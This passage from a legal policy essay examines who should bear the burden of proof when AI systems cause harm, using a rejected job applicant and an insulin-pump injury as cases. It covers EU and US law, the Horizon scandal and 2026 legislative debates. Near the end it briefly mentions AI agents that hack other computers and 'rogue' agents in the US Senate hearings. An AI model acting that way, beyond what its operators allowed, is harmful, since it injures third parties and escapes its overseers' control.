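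The Court of Justice held that if products of the same model or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective without proof that the individual one is. The Court of Justice relied on how vulnerable the patients were and how dangerous a failure would be, so the rule may not extend to every product. It also held that an operation to replace a defective pacemaker could count as damage, so the insurers did not have to prove that a hidden fault had caused an injury.

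This reasoning should suit AI products well, because every copy of a model version contains the same numbers, whereas pacemakers from one series may differ slightly. If an expert ran the insulin pump's software 10,000 times and got a dangerous dose in 30 runs, the injured man could argue that every pump with that version was defective. He would still have to connect the defect to his own seizure, perhaps by using the directive's presumption about typical damage.

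English and American courts can also infer carelessness from an accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. The doctrine applies when the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm and such accidents do not ordinarily happen with proper care. In England the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant, and the defendant can answer with a plausible explanation that does not involve carelessness. Most American states likewise allow but do not require a jury to infer negligence.

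Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. Control may be split among an employer, a vendor and the firm that runs the model. A language model can also make mistakes even when everyone has been careful, so one bad output is weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. A quadruple dose of insulin might still be enough to infer negligence, because a careful maker would have put a hard limit on what the network could order. The payroll applicant can't make that argument, because employers reject most applicants without being careless.

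### When someone has destroyed the evidence

Courts have also long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stones, they should assume the stones were the finest that would fit the setting. This is an adverse inference, in which a court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence.

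American federal courts now restrict this inference for electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in 2015, applies only if a party should have kept the information for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm. But the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

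Suppose the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days. If the applicant writes to the employer on day 40, the court will probably draw no inference from the missing log, because nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit when it was deleted. If she writes on day 10 and the employer forgets to stop the deletion, the employer has broken its duty but may avoid the presumption that the log would have helped her, because it was only careless. If a manager reads her letter and tells the vendor to let the log expire, the court may apply that presumption, but she would have to prove what the manager intended. The rule poses little risk to an employer that never keeps logs.

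### Computers that courts presume to be right

In English criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the government explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

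In principle, a defendant should find this presumption easy to rebut. Stephen Mason, a barrister who specialises in electronic evidence, writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold is low and that, once a defendant has met it, the party relying on the computer must prove the computer's integrity. In a prosecution, that proof must meet the criminal standard.

The Post Office Horizon scandal showed how much harder this was in practice. Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

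The presumption meant that prosecutors did not have to begin by proving that Horizon worked. A subpostmaster who suspected a fault had to produce evidence of it, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records. The presumption was not the only cause of the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it criticised the Post Office mainly for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon that it knew about. But a rule requiring proof of reliability would have given the Post Office a reason to investigate those problems.

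Mayer Brown notes that English law never introduced an equivalent presumption for civil cases. A party to a civil case can still have to disprove a computer's figures. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, over a shortfall of about £26,000, which he blamed on Horizon. In 2007, a High Court judge held that he had to show that the accounts were wrong, because he had signed them and was answerable to the Post Office for its money. Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost the case and faced a costs bill of about £321,000.

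Bringing back section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working, although she had no technical knowledge of them. A similar statement about Horizon from a Post Office employee might have satisfied many courts. A useful rule would need to require evidence such as error logs and test results.

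The government sought views on reform in January 2025. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it acknowledged that Horizon had exposed the limits of the presumption. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry was also concerned that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow down cases. The presumption still applied in February 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment to reinstate section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

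AI makes it harder to say what the presumption of correct operation means. Horizon was malfunctioning if it reported a shortfall that did not exist, but a face-recognition system that is right 95 per cent of the time is working as designed even when it identifies the wrong person. A court could therefore presume that the system was operating correctly and still not know whether the match was right. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the government that developers and prosecutors should have to prove the reliability of such systems. It also urged prosecutors to recognise that these systems' errors can be important evidence for the defence.

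### A proposed American rule for machine evidence

A committee that advises on the rules of evidence in American federal courts has proposed a rule that is close to the opposite of the English presumption. Rule 702 already requires a party calling a human expert to show that the expert's evidence rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, properly applied to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) explains that the new rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by submitting the output directly. The committee's example is an AI report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis.

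The rule would have a limited effect on the payroll applicant's case. If the employer offered her score of 54 as evidence that she would have been a poor clerk, it would have to show that the tool's scores were reliable. If it offered the score only to explain why it rejected her, the rule would probably not apply, because the employer would not be relying on the score as an expert opinion.

The committee published the draft for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to move it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Judges can still use an existing rule to demand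 evidence that a system produces accurate results, but they have no specific test for AI.

### How the rules apply to a refusal and an injury

The table applies each rule to the payroll applicant and to the man with the insulin pump, assuming that the relevant country's law applies.

| Rule | Applicant refused a job | Man injured by the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | She loses unless she proves that her illness counted against her | He loses unless he proves what went wrong and that it injured him |
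| EU equality law | The employer must disprove discrimination if she shows suspicious facts and her illness counts as a disability | Does not apply |
| US disparate-impact and disability law | The employer must justify the tool if she shows that it screens out disabled people | Does not apply |
| Product Liability Directive | Does not cover a lost job | The court may presume both the defect and the causal link |
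| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | The court could have presumed that a proven fault caused her score | The court could have presumed that a proven fault caused the dose |
| *Boston Scientific* | Does not apply | A dangerous fault in one software version may make every pump that runs it defective |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | Very unlikely to help, since most refusals involve no carelessness | May help, if careful makers limit the dose |
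| Adverse inference under US Rule 37(e) | Available if the employer deliberately let the log disappear after her complaint | Available if the maker deliberately did the same |
| English presumption about computers | Does not apply to her civil claim | Does not apply to his claim, but could help to convict a nurse accused of the overdose on the pump's data |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | The employer would have to show that the score was reliable before using it as evidence of her ability | The maker would have to show that an AI analysis blaming him was reliable |

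## Should the burden fall on whoever uses the system?

Existing rules help the man with the insulin pump more than the payroll applicant. Lawmakers could help her by making the employer prove that it treated her properly. The case for this is strongest when the employer has failed to keep records it could easily have kept. If the burden fell on every company that uses AI, some would pay for decisions that were proper, and others might go back to human decisions that are harder to check.

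### Evidence, choice and prevention

In *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, Rana (2026) argues that a company's responsibility grows with its control over a system, its ability to foresee or limit harm, and its exclusive access to the evidence. Rana is writing about companies' duty to respect human rights and does not propose a new rule for courts, but the same factors support one. In the applicant's case, the employer chose the tool and set the pass mark. It holds some of the evidence and could have insisted on access to the rest before signing the vendor's contract.

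The employer can also prevent errors far more cheaply than the applicant can. It could test the tool once on applications with and without career gaps, and fix the problem for every later applicant. She can look for the fault only after she has lost an interview, and she would have to pay an expert to find it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in the employer's position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that accident law should generally make that party pay.

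Rana's example is iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle an EEOC lawsuit. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, including more than 200 qualified applicants. According to the EEOC's complaint, one woman reapplied with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. A single altered application exposed the rule because it was so simple. The payroll applicant could learn little from one altered CV, since her score might have changed even if she had resubmitted the same one.

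### When does it pay to keep records?

The burden of proof also affects whether a firm keeps evidence. Suppose a firm wrongly refuses fifty people, each of whom loses 4,000 and sues. Keeping full records would cost the firm 30,000. If claimants must prove everything, 5 per cent win when the firm has no records and 60 per cent win when it has them. The firm expects to pay 10,000 if it keeps no records and 150,000 if it keeps them (120,000 in compensation plus 30,000 for the records), so it keeps none.

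Now suppose that courts presume the firm was at fault whenever records are missing, and that 90 per cent of claimants then win. The firm now expects to pay 180,000 without records but still 150,000 with them, so keeping records becomes cheaper.

In general, if *n* people sue for a loss of *L* each, records that cost *R* save the firm money only if

$$R < (p_0 - p_1)\,nL$$

where *p₀* is a claimant's chance of winning without records and *p₁* is the chance with them. Under the ordinary rule the right-hand side is −110,000, so the firm would not keep records even if they were free. Under the presumption it is 60,000, twice what the records cost.

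The result depends on how hard the presumption is to rebut. If firms without records could rebut it often enough that fewer than 75 per cent of claimants won, keeping no records would again be cheaper than keeping them.

Whether the firm keeps records depends even more on how many people sue. It keeps them only if more than 25 of the fifty do. If just five sue, it expects to pay 18,000 without records and 42,000 with them. Most people who receive an automatic rejection never complain, so a presumption may need support from group lawsuits or a regulator that fines firms for missing records. Cheaper records would also help. If they cost only 5,000, five lawsuits would make them worthwhile.

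The presumption also gives the firm more reason to avoid mistakes. Each wrongful refusal costs it 200 on average under the ordinary rule, but 2,400 under the presumption if it keeps records. A check that prevented wrongful refusals for 1,000 each would save the firm money only under the presumption.

Some claims will be unfounded. Suppose the firm refused another fifty people for good reasons, and they sue for 4,000 each. Without records, the court cannot tell them from the people the firm wronged, so they win just as often. With records, only 2 per cent of them win.

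| Rule | No records | Records | No records, with unfounded claims | Records, with unfounded claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimants prove everything | 10,000 | 150,000 | 20,000 | 154,000 |
| Fault presumed if records are missing | 180,000 | 150,000 | 360,000 | 154,000 |

Unfounded claims make records much more valuable under the presumption, because a firm without records would pay 180,000 to people it had not wronged. It could also expect more such claims than under the ordinary rule, because they would be so easy to win. Under the ordinary rule, unfounded claims hardly affect the value of records; the firm would need to face about 1,170 of them alongside the fifty genuine ones before records saved as much as they cost.

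### Weak claims, abandoned tools and small employers

Companies may settle weak claims because fighting them is expensive. If a firm spends 3,000 defending each case and cannot recover the money, fighting even an unfounded claim with a 2 per cent chance of success costs it 3,080 on average, so it would save money by settling for 2,000. This already happens under the ordinary rule, but a presumption gives a firm without records more reason to settle, because it would expect to lose 6,600 by fighting. Lawmakers could limit the problem by making claimants show some suspicious facts first, as EU equality law does, and by making the losing side pay the winner's costs. However, making losers pay would also deter people with good claims and little money.

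Companies may also stop using tools that do more good than harm. Suppose the firm's tool saves it 100,000 compared with having recruiters read every CV. The firm would gain 90,000 overall under the ordinary rule but lose 50,000 under the presumption, so it may go back to recruiters. This may be a good result, since the tool's errors do 200,000 of harm. But if recruiters would wrongly refuse eighty people, and only 5 per cent of them could prove it, the switch would save the firm money and harm thirty more applicants. The best answer to this objection is to apply similar record-keeping rules to human decisions.

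Small employers have a stronger complaint. Keeping records would cost 30,000 but save an employer that wrongly refuses five people only 6,000 in compensation, so it has little reason to keep them. It may also be unable to get the evidence from its vendor, because it cannot negotiate the vendor's standard contract. If the vendor kept the records for twenty such employers, each employer's share of the cost would be 1,500, less than the 6,000 it would save. The law could require vendors to keep these records and let employers recover compensation from a vendor whose tool or missing records caused the loss. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, treats developers and deployers separately and has a section on "unconscionable" limits on liability, according to the contents listed by congress.wiki.

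The user of an AI system may be an individual rather than a company. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses it causes. A rule that put the burden of proof on users would have to exempt people like them, because they have even less access to the evidence than a small employer.

### Can a company disprove what nobody can explain?

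Courts regularly establish facts using technology that judges do not understand or cannot inspect. This weakens an objection a company might raise, that a presumption of fault would make it liable every time because it cannot prove how an opaque tool reached a decision.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the United Nations set up in 1993, often had to do this. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, forensic evidence from mass graves supported survivors' accounts of the killing of thousands of Bosnian Muslim men. In *Popović*, defence experts attacked the DNA matching that prosecutors had used to identify victims, but the judges concluded that the challenge only strengthened the case for the matching's reliability. In *Tolimir*, the United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth on condition that nobody discussed in court how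 it had obtained them. The tribunal still admitted the images because it trusted their source.

The judges could reach firm conclusions without knowing exactly how each technology worked. They asked whether separate pieces of evidence agreed, whether the other side could challenge them, and whether they were genuine. The employer could meet similar tests without explaining the model's internals, by scoring the applicant's CV repeatedly with and without the gap, letting her expert repeat the exercise, and proving that it had used the original version of the tool.

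The satellite images are a poor precedent for the employer, though, because they came from a government that was not on trial. A court should be more suspicious of records that a defendant made about its own conduct. The tribunal's experience also supports the applicant less than it seems to, because its prosecutors had the burden of proof and still managed without full transparency. If the applicant could get the records and have the tool rerun, she might be able to prove her case under the ordinary rule, so access to evidence may matter more to her than who has the burden.

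### Are machines held to a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues object that people demand more of algorithms than of human decision-makers. They point out that we accept people's explanations in terms of beliefs and reasons without asking what happened in their brains. Those explanations may also be inaccurate, since people are often unaware of what influenced them. Zerilli and his colleagues conclude that we should require only the same kind of explanation from algorithms.

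Research on judges adds to their case. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, fifty federal judges in the north-eastern United States proposed sentences for the same files. In one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88 per cent. A 2011 Israeli study found that parole boards became much less generous as a session went on and more generous again after a meal break. Critics replied that the order of cases might explain this, since prisoners without lawyers tended to come last.

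By comparison, the least consistent AI judge in Ayyagari's tests changed 9.7 per cent of its verdicts between identical runs. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but an employer could reasonably ask why it must disprove bias in its software when a rejected applicant would have to prove bias in a recruiter.

In many discrimination cases, however, she would not have to prove all of it. European courts accepted this principle for human decisions decades before language models existed, when the employer in *Danfoss* had to justify its opaque pay system.

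Expecting more records from software users is also practical, because an employer can store everything its tool read and score the same CV again a year later, which it cannot do with a recruiter. Asking the employer to keep evidence that is easy to keep does not hold machines to a stricter standard of fairness. The double-standard argument is much more persuasive against a rule that presumes fault simply because a company used AI, because that rule would favour an employer that hired an equally biased recruiter and kept no records.

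### Other ways to divide the risk

Lawmakers have several alternatives to a general shift in the burden, and each leaves the payroll applicant with something different to prove.

| Design | What she would still have to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | That the tool wrongly cost her the interview | Does not supply the missing evidence |
| Presumption where records are missing | Enough facts to start a claim | Works only if enough people sue or a regulator checks |
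| Duties on the provider | That the vendor broke a duty and this affected her | May miss the employer's own choices, such as the pass mark |
| Compulsory insurance | Everything she has to prove now | Guarantees payment only after she wins |
| Ban on unexplainable tools | That the employer used a banned tool | May replace a useful tool with worse human decisions |

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. It suits the insulin pump, because a seizure is plainly a harm, but it works badly for hiring. An employer with one vacancy must reject almost everyone, so a rejection does not show that anything went wrong. The applicant would still have to prove that the tool counted her illness against her, and without records she would probably fail. Strict liability would therefore give the employer no new reason to keep records.

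A presumption limited to missing records deals directly with that problem. Ideally, a court would presume only what the missing record could have shown. If the employer lost the tool's comment on the applicant's CV, the court could presume that the comment mentioned the gap, but would have no reason to presume that the employer also falsified her qualifications. The law would need to specify what a record must contain, or firms could comply by storing almost nothing.

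Duties on the vendor make sense for records that only the vendor can keep and for faults that it can fix for hundreds of employers at once. They should not replace the employer's duties, because the employer sets the pass mark and decides whether anyone reviews the rejections. An employer that could shift all responsibility to the vendor would also have less reason to choose a careful one.

Compulsory insurance protects claimants when a company cannot pay. Insurers might also charge less to firms that keep good records, as some car insurers do for drivers who install a tracking device. But an insurer pays only once someone has established liability, so it too benefits when claimants lack evidence. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, while operators of other systems would have had to prove that they were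 not at fault. The Commission proposed the milder AI Liability Directive instead.

A ban avoids the problem of proof by keeping unexplainable systems out of certain decisions. The European Parliament took this position on politics in November 2026, voting 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution saying that AI should not lead to purely automated political decisions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). A ban is easiest to justify when a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom and a readable model works about as well. It may be excessive for hiring, since testing can reveal most of what an applicant needs to know. It would also achieve little if a recruiter's hasty approval were enough to comply.

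For the payroll applicant, the best of these designs is a presumption that applies when records are missing, together with a duty on the vendor to keep and hand over its share of the records. Strict liability is better suited to physical injury.

### The debate in the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament argued about liability in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the AI Liability Directive, and he blamed its withdrawal on "big reluctance" in the Council, where national governments vote (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some of the same ground.

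Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares's publication that this leaves a gap. Fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to a manufacturer that has to pay for the damage when its phone charger explodes. Stanciuc reports that van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

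The main opposition came from the centre-right. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member, said that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules, and accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a "different planet". *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. But the split does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for an international AI inspection system with liability requirements.

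The phone charger comparison is persuasive for physical damage, which the Product Liability Directive already covers. It is less helpful for refusals, where the hard part is establishing whether anything went wrong. Benifei's point about proof applies much more directly to the payroll applicant.

### The proposals in the US Senate

The American debate in late 2026 was mostly about AI agents that hack other computers. The Trump administration favours liability in principle but opposes new rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new ones. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and there are few precedents on whether a model's developer or its user should pay.

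At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley proposed making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is a demanding standard for claimants, who would need to know what the company knew. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Ohm also warned that some criminal laws require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions,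 lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

The AI LEAD Act is broader. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one causes harm, to give companies a reason to put safety first. Whether someone could sue under it over a lost interview would depend on how courts read its definition of harm.

Separate talks among Senate leaders came closer to shifting the burden of proof. Negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers would have had to justify themselves to the government, but this would not necessarily have helped an injured person in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe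 models* that the plan covered only the most advanced models and would have overridden state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it might have removed protections such as Connecticut's rule against using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). They take over in January 2027, but President Trump has rejected new AI safeguards and could veto their bills. Most of the proposals so far would do little for the payroll applicant, because they focus on hacking and catastrophic risks and barely address ordinary employers who use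 AI to reject applicants.
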